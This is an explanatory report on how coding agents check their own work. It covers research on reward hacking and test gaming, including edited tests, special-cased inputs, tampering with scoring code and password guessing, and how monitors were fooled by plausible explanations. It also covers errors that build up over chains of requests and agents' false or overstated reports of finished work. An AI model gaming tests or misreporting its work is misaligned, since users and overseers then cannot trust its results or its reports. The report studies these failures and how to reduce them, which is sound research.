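A bug report gives the agent an example of wrong behaviour from somebody else, which a new feature often lacks. The agent can turn the report into a test, confirm that the test fails on the current code, fix the code and run the test again. The first failure shows that the test triggers some fault, and the report supplies the expected result.

In Xu and Wu's study, 54% of the comparable passing checks failed on the original code and passed on the agent's, so the agent often tested this way without special instructions. They also cite SWT-Bench, an earlier benchmark in which discarding patches that failed such tests substantially increased the share of remaining patches that were correct. The method can still mislead if the test covers only one symptom of a bug, because the agent may fix that symptom and leave the rest.

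Even unreliable tests may help an agent choose between possible patches. Kuang and colleagues' system, REAgent, turns a bug report into detailed requirements. It then writes a patch and ten test scripts, and scores the patch by the share of scripts it passes. If the patch fails any script, the system revises the requirements and tries again, for up to four rounds in the main experiment.

The researchers checked the scripts against the developers' real fixes. After four rounds, only 30.5% to 56.1% of the scripts were correct, depending on the model and benchmark. Yet the system solved 29.2% of the problems on average, compared with 21.5% when a language model judged the requirements directly instead of using the tests. The experiment used DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus on 100 problems sampled from each of three benchmarks.

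Wrong tests can be harmless here because the system only needs to rank its attempts. Suppose four of the ten scripts are correct and the other six give the same results for every patch. A correct patch will score four points more than a patch that fails all the correct scripts. But if the wrong scripts are based on the same misunderstanding as a wrong patch, they will score that patch higher than a correct one.

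Much of the gain could also have come from producing more usable patches rather than from telling right behaviour from wrong. With the tests, 78% of the patches had a valid format and could be applied to the code, compared with 53% without them. Among those patches, about 37% solved the problem with the tests and 40% without them. This doesn't show that the tests failed to improve the repairs, because the extra patches may have come from harder problems. Kuang and colleagues also compared the tests with a model's judgment, not with having no check at all.

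### What separates a useful self-test from an empty one

The meaning of a pass depends most on where the test's expected answer comes from. It can come from a bug report, an earlier version of the program or a test that a person wrote before the agent started. If it comes only from the agent's interpretation of the request, a pass shows that the code matches that interpretation.

Confirming that a test fails before the change is helpful for repairs, but much less so for new features. A test of a feature that doesn't exist yet will fail whatever its expected answer is. Suppose that the shop from the refund example later notices that it paid back $110 on a $100 order and reports this to the agent as a bug. The agent could then have these three tests:

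| Test | Result before the change | What a pass afterwards supports |
|---|---|---|
| The old test of a full refund | Passes | Full refunds still work in the tested case |
| The agent's test for the new feature, which expects refunds of $60 and $50 to go through | Fails, because partial refunds don't exist yet | The code matches the agent's reading of the rule |
| A test from the later bug report, which expects the $50 refund to be refused | Fails, because the shop pays it | The reported fault is gone in this case |

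The second and third tests use the same numbers, and both go from failing to passing. Only the third is evidence that the limit works as the shop intended, because the shop supplied the answer.

Even the third test has to run the same code that staff use to issue refunds. If it calls an internal function that the refund button doesn't use, it could pass while the shop still pays out $110. A pass would also cover only two refunds made one after the other, so it wouldn't support a report that refunds can never exceed the amount paid.

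## Do agents shape code or tests merely to pass?

Agents sometimes shape code or tests merely to pass, and how often they do so depends heavily on the situation. When researchers gave leading 2025 models tests that no correct program could pass, several models passed them anyway in about half of the tasks. Figures for 2026 models are lower, but most of these figures either measure a slightly different behaviour or combine this one with other kinds of misconduct.

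The failure in the refund example was an honest blind spot. The agent's code and its test shared a misreading, and nothing in the project contradicted it. Suppose instead that the accountant's test had been in the suite, where the agent could read it. The test refunds $60 and then $50 on a $100 order and expects a refusal the second time. The agent's code fails, and the right repair is to add up earlier refunds. But the agent could also get a pass in other ways:

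- It could special-case the tested input, by refusing a refund of exactly $50 after one of exactly $60.
- It could weaken the test by changing the expected answer, or delete it.
- It could build only what the test checks, by adding the limit to a function that the test calls and the refund button doesn't.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. A person can often distinguish it from a misreading by trying a similar case, without knowing what the agent intended. Code that special-cases the test refuses a second refund of $50 but pays one of $51, which no reading of the rule would explain, whereas code based on a misreading pays both.

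### Why training can produce this

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software tests each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in passing attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the tests, a shortcut that passes them gets the same reward as a real fix.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard task. In 90 it tries to repair the fault, and 9 of those pass. In the other 10 it special-cases the test, and 8 of those pass. Training rewards the 17 attempts that pass, so almost half of the rewarded attempts are special-casing, even though the model did it in only a tenth of its attempts.

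*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, argues that this problem grows during training, because a stronger model finds more ways to pass tests without doing what the user wanted. Faulty training tasks probably make it worse, because a model can pass their tests only by fitting its work to the tests. The team found some tests that were unrelated to the task's instructions and others that expected a spelling mistake in the output.

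The team also used an automated reviewer to check training attempts by one model, Qwen-Turbo, for suspicious behaviour. The reviewer flagged 30.0% of attempts for fitting code to visible tests, 8.3% for tampering with the software that runs the evaluation, and 3.7% for tampering with the tests' expected results. These attempts passed less often than the average of 60%, and the team infers that its earlier security measures had removed much of the advantage of such behaviour. However, a model may take shortcuts mainly on tasks it is already failing, in which case the shortcuts could still have raised its chances of passing.

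Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a related problem outside coding. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, and rewarded attempts that guessed one. Anthropic then tested its models in environments that had not shown this flaw, and every model tried to guess credentials in every run. Anthropic concluded that the behavior had spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. An audit found that about half of Anthropic's computer-use training environments encouraged or allowed such shortcuts, and the company withdrew these from future training until it could improve them.

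### Tests that no correct program can pass

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that models such as OpenAI's o3 were cheating on its research engineering tasks. In one case, a model replaced the function that measures time to mislead the scoring software. Such cases are hard to count because a pass obtained by a shortcut looks the same in the results as a legitimate one.

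*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents shape code or tests merely to pass. It takes existing programming tasks and alters the tests to contradict the written description. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input was 2, but the altered test expected 3. A second version keeps the original test and adds another that contradicts it. The agent is told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it finds a faulty one. An agent that followed these instructions would score 0%.

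The tasks included 349 repairs to real open-source projects. In the version with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of these repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. In the version with a single altered answer, GPT-5 passed 76% of the repairs, but only 2.9% of a separate set of short, self-contained problems.

Some of the passes with a single altered answer may be weaker evidence than they seem that an agent wrote code merely to pass. Developers sometimes trust an existing test over a brief description of what a project needs, and an agent might do the same. This explanation is less convincing when the tests contradict each other.

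The percentages also don't measure how often agents game tests in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists, though it does happen there too. Zhong and colleagues had another model look for cheating in successful attempts at the original, solvable tasks. They then read some of the flagged attempts themselves and found that most were real cases, including edited tests and special-cased inputs.

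### A perfect score without the requested library

An agent can also pass fair tests while failing to deliver what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot command-line agent to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a reusable library that other programs could build on. The agent had the original table as its specification, so it could look up how any feature should behave.

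The researchers wrote 222 tests that operated the table in a browser. A browser can't open a library directly, so the tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library to do its work. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each did nine runs. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

In the six runs without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. The agent in the other run never used the tests, and its library passed 161. But in 7 of those 11 runs, the demo page did some of the library's work. In each, at least one of four main features, such as sorting or selecting rows, was missing from the library or present but unused. One run produced no library.

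Ma and colleagues confirmed this by switching off parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, they disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo page had its own copy of that code. When they did the same in a Claude run whose demo page used the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

It isn't clear whether to call this gaming. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. Others may have lost sight of the library while working through a list of failing tests. Either way, the user has the same problem, and might well prefer an unfinished library that passes 165 tests to a demo page that passes 222. The study covers one task, with three runs for each combination of model and instructions, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

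### Rates for 2026 models

The closest comparison with ImpossibleBench comes from *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers more realistic work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, while another model simulated the results of tool calls.

| Model | Setting | Behaviour counted | Rate |
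|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | Reward hacking | 45.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | Reward hacking | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Coding tasks during training | Obtaining answers or hidden tests from outside the task, and earning a reward for it | About 0.06% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated Codex tasks | Any lower-severity misbehaviour | 19.46% |
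| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated Codex tasks | Any lower-severity misbehaviour | 13.62% |

The 0.06% rate is the lowest Anthropic measured for any of its recent models, but it is a poor indication of how often the model tries. On the coding tasks that recent models shared, Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of training runs, with Mythos 5.1 at the bottom of that range. Most attempts therefore earned no reward, but a user's own project may be less well protected than a training environment. The classifier also didn't check for edited tests or special-cased inputs.

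OpenAI's figures include overconfident reports and several other problems besides reward hacking, so the rate for test gaming alone must be lower. OpenAI reports that reward hacking was among the categories that declined between the two models. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning more often showed awareness of being evaluated (9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for the other model), and such awareness may make a model behave better than it would in ordinary use.

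### What a reviewer can see in the diff

Many of these shortcuts leave visible marks in the code, although each mark can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign in the diff | How it produces a pass | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new expected answer in an existing test | The test now agrees with the code | The user asked for different behaviour |
| A deleted or skipped test | The failing check no longer runs | The feature no longer exists |
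| A condition that matches a test's exact names or values | The code is right only for the tested case | The value is a real limit or category |
| A new rule for when two values count as equal | A wrong result matches the expected one | The program needs its own comparison, for example between currencies |
| A counter that changes the result of repeated calls | The same input gives whichever answer the test wants next | The feature is meant to limit repeated use |

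The examples Zhong and colleagues published are fairly blatant. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test's condition from "is not" to "is" and added a comment to justify it. GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text and commented that this was to satisfy the tests. A reviewer can't rely on such comments, but can always ask why the program needs the new condition.

Where a reviewer should look for cheating depends on the model. On the repairs with contradictory tests, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more varied ways, with much of the cheating in the program's own code. Edited tests are the easiest sign to spot, but Agarwal and colleagues found that teams often merge changes to tests, among other work, without review.

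An agent's explanation of a change can also mislead. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated settings in Django. Its code still gave priority to an outdated setting, as the altered test required, and the agent described this as backward compatibility. A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger repairs.

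Some fitted work can't be recognised from the diff and the test results alone. A reviewer of the data table would have seen a library, a demo page and 222 passes, and would have had to trace the code to discover that the page didn't use the library. In Gao's Django example, a faulty fix to how Django flushes its output and another model's correct fix both turned the project's test from a failure into a pass, so that test couldn't distinguish them. A more revealing test of the data table would be a small program, written by somebody else, that uses the library without the demo page.

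### What lowered the rate, and at what cost

**Clearer instructions** are the easiest remedy, but their effect varies widely. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% when told to stop and report faulty tests. With the stricter instructions, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Neither model did detectably worse on the original problems. On the larger repairs, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. An instruction against hacking lowered Claude Mythos Preview's rate from 37.5% to 20.0%. In the data table experiment, some runs included a reminder to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", but two of the three GPT-5.5 runs with this reminder still bypassed parts of the library.

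**Restricting access to the tests** works more reliably. An agent that can read the tests but not change them can still use them to find real mistakes, and Zhong and colleagues found that agents maintained their performance on solvable tasks. Read-only access helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it doesn't prevent special-casing. A person also has to update the tests whenever a request changes the intended behaviour. Hiding the tests completely brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. The unfinished data table libraries suggest the same trade-off.

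Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person also greatly reduced cheating on the larger repairs, at least with OpenAI's models. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a small loss on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Someone then has to handle the flagged tasks, which brings back one of the checkpoints that autonomous agents were supposed to remove. Limiting retries also helps a little. Across all the models, allowing several submissions raised the success rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, but raised cheating on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

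Model developers can also penalise shortcuts during training. The Qwen team added a monitor that read the full record of each attempt and reduced the reward when it found a suspicious pattern, such as a search for the published fix. On average across three benchmarks, the share of tasks the model passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, while the share it passed with one fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have thought the monitor had made the model worse. The same monitor also determined which passes counted as clean, and it would have missed any shortcut not yet on its list, which the team had to keep extending as training went on.

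## What happens when errors go unnoticed and work continues?

Suppose the developer in the refund example accepts the work and the next day asks for a page where customers can request partial refunds. The new page will call the refund function, which still has the faulty limit. The agent will probably treat the existing code as correct unless something contradicts it, whether the fault came from a misreading or a shortcut.

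In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens when agents keep working with nobody checking. Ten models each worked through series of 20 requests, and on average the finished project passed all the hidden tests in 51% of attempts. Much of the loss comes from a small chance of failure on each request adding up over the series, but an unnoticed mistake also makes the next request more likely to fail.

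### Twenty requests without feedback

Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, built the benchmark BOBA-Bench from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They took 280 stretches in which the developers had changed code and tests together, and turned each into a chain of 20 requests. Language models wrote the requests from the developers' tests, which the agents never saw.

The agent receives each request in a new conversation, with no access to the earlier conversations. It can see the project as the previous request left it, including the history of changes. It can run any tests and decides when the work is ready to submit. Hidden tests then check the new behaviour and everything that earlier requests established. The agent is never shown the result, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass. Each model attempted every chain of requests eight times.

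| Model | Requests completed within chains | Chains correct at the end | Chains with no error at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
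| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

The first column understates how well the agents handled new work. A request counts as incomplete if a test from an earlier request was already failing and still fails afterwards, so one mistake at request 5 can make the next 15 requests count as incomplete too. New failures occurred at only 8.6% of requests.

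Cuadron and Gupta also report that agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time. Their closest detailed results are for single requests on the developers' own code, where models succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. Those requests were probably somewhat easier than average, because they came from points that the agent had also reached with correct code of its own. Most of the drop from 95% to between 66% and 84% therefore comes from counting inherited failures, and a smaller part from agents doing worse on the new work.

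### Small failure rates add up

A chain stays free of errors only if all 20 requests succeed and none of them breaks earlier work. As long as a chain was still clean, agents failed at 3% to 6% of requests, depending on the model. If the failures are independent, the chance of a clean chain is:

- 0.97^20 = 54% with a 3% failure rate
- 0.94^20 = 29% with a 6% failure rate

These figures are close to the best and worst results in the last column, 55.8% and 27.5%. With each model's own failure rate, the formula overestimates the result by at most 2.9 percentage points. Dijkstra applied the same calculation to programs with many parts. For 95% of chains to have no failures, an agent could fail at only about one request in 390.

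The last column counts a chain as spoiled at the first error, whatever happens afterwards, so it doesn't show that errors spread. An agent with the same failure rate would do just as badly on 20 unrelated tasks in 20 separate projects. The difference between the success rates for single requests (95%) and chains (51%) isn't evidence of spreading either, since 20 independent requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time.

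The share of chains that are correct at the end is 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the share that are correct throughout, because agents sometimes repair a mistake during later work. In one chain, Claude Fable 5 broke two tests at request 4, and both passed again after request 7. But only 27% of the tests that failed at some point passed again, usually within one or two requests, and only 21% of the chains that went wrong ended up fully correct.

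The formula is also a poor guide to any particular project. On the first attempt, each of the ten models completed the same 46 chains, and none completed another 44. If the models had failed independently, we would expect less than one chain in each group. When two models both went wrong in the same chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, so switching to another model often would not have avoided the mistake.

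### Worse code or unnoticed mistakes?

To find out whether errors spread, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents requests that started from different code. They first compared the developers' code with code the agent had written itself, using only cases where both had passed every hidden test so far. The agent could retry until its code passed. Across eleven models, the success rate on the next request averaged only one point lower when the agent built on its own code. The difference was statistically clear for three models, at 3 to 4 points. However, the comparison leaves out 40 to 64 of the 140 projects for each model, because the agent never produced suitable starting code for them.

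They then let five models continue after an unnoticed mistake and counted only failures of the next request's own tests. These requests failed 22% to 30% of the time, an average of 18 points more often than requests that followed verified work. But requests that come after a mistake may simply be harder. Three of the models therefore also attempted the same requests starting from the developers' correct code:

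| Model | Failed on the developers' code | Failed after the agent's own mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

For Claude Fable 5, harder requests explain about half of the original gap, and the remaining 8.7 points could be due to chance. The differences for the other two models are clear. Agent-written code made little difference when it was correct, so Cuadron and Gupta blame the unnoticed mistakes rather than the general quality of the code.

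It is less clear how the mistakes affect later work. The gap was still 14 to 26 points when the next request didn't touch the faulty code, although these estimates are very uncertain. If the agent were simply building on the faulty lines, the gap should shrink in those cases. One possible explanation is that a failed hidden test is often a sign of other faults nearby that no test has covered yet.

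*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with different agents. Over 1,996 later tasks, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on a history of agent-written changes than when they built on the developers' history. The difference disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests.

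Neither result means that agent-written code is as good as human code in other respects. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 15 slightly older models repeatedly extended their own programs. Their code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source projects, measured by redundant and duplicated lines. In 77% of runs, complexity also became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated. Code like this can pass its tests and still be hard for a person to review.

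### How the mistakes got past the agents

In a chain of requests from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, request 8 was to add three labels, any one of which would turn a function into a command when a programmer put it above the function. GPT-5.6 Sol built this correctly. Request 9 was to make the labels work together on one function, and did not mention using a label alone.

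In its new conversation, the agent searched the project's history for earlier behaviour it should preserve. It found that the labels came from the latest change, its own work on request 8, and concluded that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then redesigned the labels, and two of them no longer worked alone. All 41 tests it could see for that part of the program passed, and it reported the work complete. Two of the hidden tests from request 8 now failed, and kept failing until the end of the chain.

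A regression is a change that breaks something that worked before. Regressions made up 44% of the first failures in a chain of requests, and 85% of these regressions broke something from an earlier request, typically about three requests back. In 38.5% of all first failures, the new feature passed all its own tests and only older behaviour broke, so a person who tried only the new feature would have found nothing wrong.

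The agents' own tests rarely prevented this. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often (8.3%) as submissions overall (8.6%). Self-tests were also weak evidence on single tasks.

The projects' visible tests were also out of date, because the developers' new tests stayed hidden and the instructions told agents not to modify tests. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests from earlier requests in the project. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the two models with reliable results, this raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points and removed more than half of their failures in that setting. Some of the gain may have come from names and conventions in the tests that helped with the next request. Still, a team that keeps a test for every finished feature should see fewer regressions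 than occurred in BOBA-Bench.

### Asking another agent

Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether agents could find these mistakes by reviewing finished work. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and could write and run tests before deciding. On average they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones, while GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong ones but rejected 58% of the correct ones. The three GPT models were also much more lenient toward their own mistakes, although nobody told them who had written the code.

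In ordinary use, far fewer than half of the submissions would be wrong. If Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 1,000 submissions and 8.6% were wrong, as in the chains, it would reject about 20 of the 86 wrong ones and about 71 of the 914 correct ones. More than three quarters of its rejections would be false alarms.

This was a difficult test for a reviewer because the agent that made each mistake had already failed to notice it. Other evidence on model reviewers is more encouraging in some settings, but these results give little reason to let an agent's approval replace an outside check on a long chain of steps.

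### What one message from outside achieves

Next, Cuadron and Gupta tested how much an agent improves if somebody tells it that something is wrong, without saying what. Whenever the agent's work on a request failed hidden tests, they sent it the same request again in a new conversation and told it that external verification had failed. The agent had one chance to repair the work before the next request.

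With these messages, the share of chains correct at the end rose from 51% to 59% on average. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3 and was statistically clear for seven of the ten models. But the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test at some point also rose, by 3 to 9 points, probably because an agent that no longer has a memory of writing the code has to work it out again before changing it.

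After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as after verified work, and Cuadron and Gupta conclude from this that a repaired mistake no longer harms the requests that follow. But the mistakes that agents managed to repair may have been in easier parts of the project, so it's fairer to include failed repairs too. With those included, in the experiment with five models, the next request failed 15% to 25% of the time after a message, compared with 22% to 30% without one. The message reduced the harm to later requests, but much of it remained.

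When the message named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round, compared with 16.8% after the bare message. Repeating the bare message for up to four rounds raised the repair rate only to 28.8%. But naming the tests led the agent to break other tests more often, in 12.0% of repair rounds instead of 7.2%.

The bare message came from hidden tests that caught every failure they covered and raised no false alarms. A person trying out the program will miss some failures and sometimes object to correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated such mistaken objections on 100 chains. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 76% of the chains with accurate messages and 69% with no messages. When it was also told that half of its correct submissions were wrong, it completed 67%, so the messages no longer helped. When it was told this about one in ten correct submissions, it completed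 71%, but the drop from 76% could be due to chance.

### How far the results carry

Some of the recorded failures were probably not the agents' fault. Language models wrote the requests and checked them against the tests, and people have not yet reviewed them. Models used to examine the 4,787 failed requests classified 795 (about one in six) as caused by a hidden test that was stricter than the request or contradicted it. If one in six failures were excluded from a 5% failure rate, the predicted share of clean chains would rise from 36% to 43%. However, the hidden tests can't detect damage to behaviour they don't cover.

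The projects were all in Python and mostly small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start. The agents ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple harness. Four models also tried 58 of the chains in three other harnesses, including Codex, and none completed more chains than in mini-swe-agent.

Starting a new conversation for every request may affect results more than the harness does. Cuadron and Gupta did this in their main experiment, but in earlier runs they kept one conversation going through the whole chain. Claude Fable 5 completed all 20 requests without a failure in 65.7% of chains in the earlier runs, compared with 38.2% in the main experiment. The three other models tested both ways also did 11 to 15 points better in the earlier runs. Other settings differed too, so the difference can't be attributed to the conversation alone, but some of the mistakes may occur because agents no longer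 have the context from earlier requests. A developer who opens a new session for each task creates the same problem.

Cuadron and Gupta deliberately left out a person who tries the software between requests. The benchmark by Feng and colleagues is closer to that situation because a simulated user gradually extends a request. It has fewer stages per task (two to eight), covers five programming languages and keeps one conversation going throughout. On average, the models completed 51.6% of the tasks when they received no failure reports and 64.1% when they did.

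The gain is larger than in BOBA-Bench, perhaps because the simulated user reported what had gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra gained only about 3 points in each benchmark. Even with a user present, 11.4% of the requirements that had already worked failed at a later check. Agents did worse still when given all the requirements at the start, completing only 40.3% of tasks. Splitting work into smaller requests can therefore help, even though each extra request could break something.

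## Can the agent's report of its work be believed?

An agent that breaks earlier work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the cleo project, may still report that everything is complete. Most statements in agents' work reports are accurate, but Yang, He and colleagues (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the 435 reports they checked from real coding sessions (37.24%). In a separate set of claims that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported, most overstated what the work had achieved.

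### What depends on the report

A developer who reads the whole diff doesn't depend on the agent's report, but one who doesn't will use it to decide which parts to check, or whether to check anything. In the refund example, the statement that all 14 tests pass gives the developer little reason to open the new test that exposes the mistake.

Other agents rely on these reports too, since an agent that takes over a task in a new conversation often depends on notes from previous sessions. In one case Yang and colleagues studied, a project had six pending to-do files and an agent added four more. It reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14 instead of 10, and the project's status file also contained the wrong total. If the user hadn't happened to notice the jump and ask about it, the next agent to read that file would have started from the wrong figure, with no obvious reason to recount.

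### A real edit that had no effect

In another case, a user's program kept failing because its database lacked some tables it needed. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables at startup. It then reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them.

The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent examined the routine itself only after the user complained. The routine read a list of database commands in chunks and threw away any chunk that began with a comment (a note for human readers). Every chunk began with one, so the routine threw away all the commands.

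The agent had made the edit it described, and a reviewer would have found the new calls in the diff. But the agent had inferred from the edit that the tables would exist, without checking. To test the claim, a reviewer would have had to restart the program and look for the tables.

### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

To get clear cases, Yang and colleagues looked for conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. They drew these from a larger collection of complaints compiled by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They could classify 339 claims by comparing them with the record of the work:

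| Kind of claim | Share | What the agent reported | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | All changes to a page's domain menus are in place | The agent had updated one form, but the page's other controls still used plain text boxes |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | Pending to-dos went from 6 to 14 | There were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One audio component carries no sound, which causes the silence | No test had isolated that component as the cause |
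| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new fix is already in a certain pull request | The pull request had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit two categories.

Agents overstate success in several ways. In 110 claims, the agent reported something as complete or correct when a required part was missing or still wrong. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request hadn't changed.

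In another 71 claims, the promised behaviour failed under some condition. For example, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default. The refund agent's report also belongs in this group, because its limit works for a single refund but not for several. The remaining 56 claims resemble the database case, in which the agent treated a completed step as proof of a further effect.

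The 69.3% is probably too high an estimate of how much of the problem is overstated success. A user who is told that a feature works will often try it and find that it doesn't, but is much less likely to check a count or an explanation of why something broke. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours problems that users noticed and agents admitted.

### False claims and unsupported ones

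The total of 14 to-dos was false. Other claims go beyond the evidence without contradicting it, and may be true.

In one session, an agent ran a tool that looks for errors and formatting problems. It filtered out everything except a summary line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean." But the tool can print the same summary when it has found problems, so the line showed only that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error, but the agent's claim would have been just as unsupported if that check had found nothing.

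The 37.24% covers both kinds, so it isn't the share of reports that contain a falsehood. Yang and colleagues marked a claim as unsupported only if there was evidence against it or if it asserted something specific that went beyond what the record established. They didn't mark a claim as unsupported just because the agent hadn't run a test.

A false claim needs correcting, but an unsupported one may need only the missing check. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock in place of the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally. When the user next tried to start it, it hung. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the result of the standalone test and said that startup in the real program still needed to be checked.

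### How common the problem is

Yang and colleagues based the 37.24% figure on a random sample of sessions, taking one report from each whether or not the user had complained. One researcher compared each report's claims with the conversation and tool results that preceded it, and another verified the judgments. Of the 162 reports with unfaithful claims, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

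Individual claims were more reliable than whole reports. Yang and colleagues later tested a detector on 2,356 of these claims, from 409 reports. Their published detection rates imply that 484 of the claims, or about one in five, were unfaithful. The reports averaged nearly six claims each. If the unfaithful claims were spread at random, almost three quarters of the reports would contain at least one. The actual share was about half that, so unfaithful claims cluster in certain reports, partly because some reports contain more claims than others. A reader who finds one unfaithful claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of the report.

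The sample came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers on public projects agreed to share. Tang and colleagues, who used the same collection, report that Claude models produced 94.9% of its annotated responses. The rate could be quite different for other models or inside companies. It may also be too low for these sessions, because the researchers couldn't resolve some claims from the record.

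Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, to search the conversations for problems that had led the developer to correct the agent or object to its work. After a second pass removed poorly supported cases, 16,118 episodes remained. The agent had misreported the status of its own work in 22.58% of them, or about 3,640.

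In one of these episodes, a developer asked an agent to verify item by item that a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

The 22.58% is a share of the problems that developers raised, not of sessions or reports. It excludes any false claim that the developer believed, ignored or silently fixed, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents misreport their work. Misreporting was still one of the more common complaints, behind breaking the developer's explicit rules (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). A problem could fall into more than one category.

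Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of a growing problem, but the evidence for that is weak. Total episodes per user message fell over the same period, so inaccurate reports could have become a larger share without becoming more frequent. Command-line sessions also became more common, and inaccurate reports accounted for 26.66% of their episodes, compared with 20.36% in code editors. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

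### What it takes to sort out a bad report

Yang and colleagues also traced what happened after users challenged a claim. Across 286 cases, dealing with the problem involved an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer than the rest. In one case in ten, the recorded activity exceeded 32 minutes.

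These figures don't measure the developer's effort directly. The measured time excluded the gap between the agent's message and the developer's next one, when the developer would have been reading or trying the software. It also included repairs that would have been needed even if the agent had reported honestly. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository, for example, would have had to push again even if it had reported the mistake itself.

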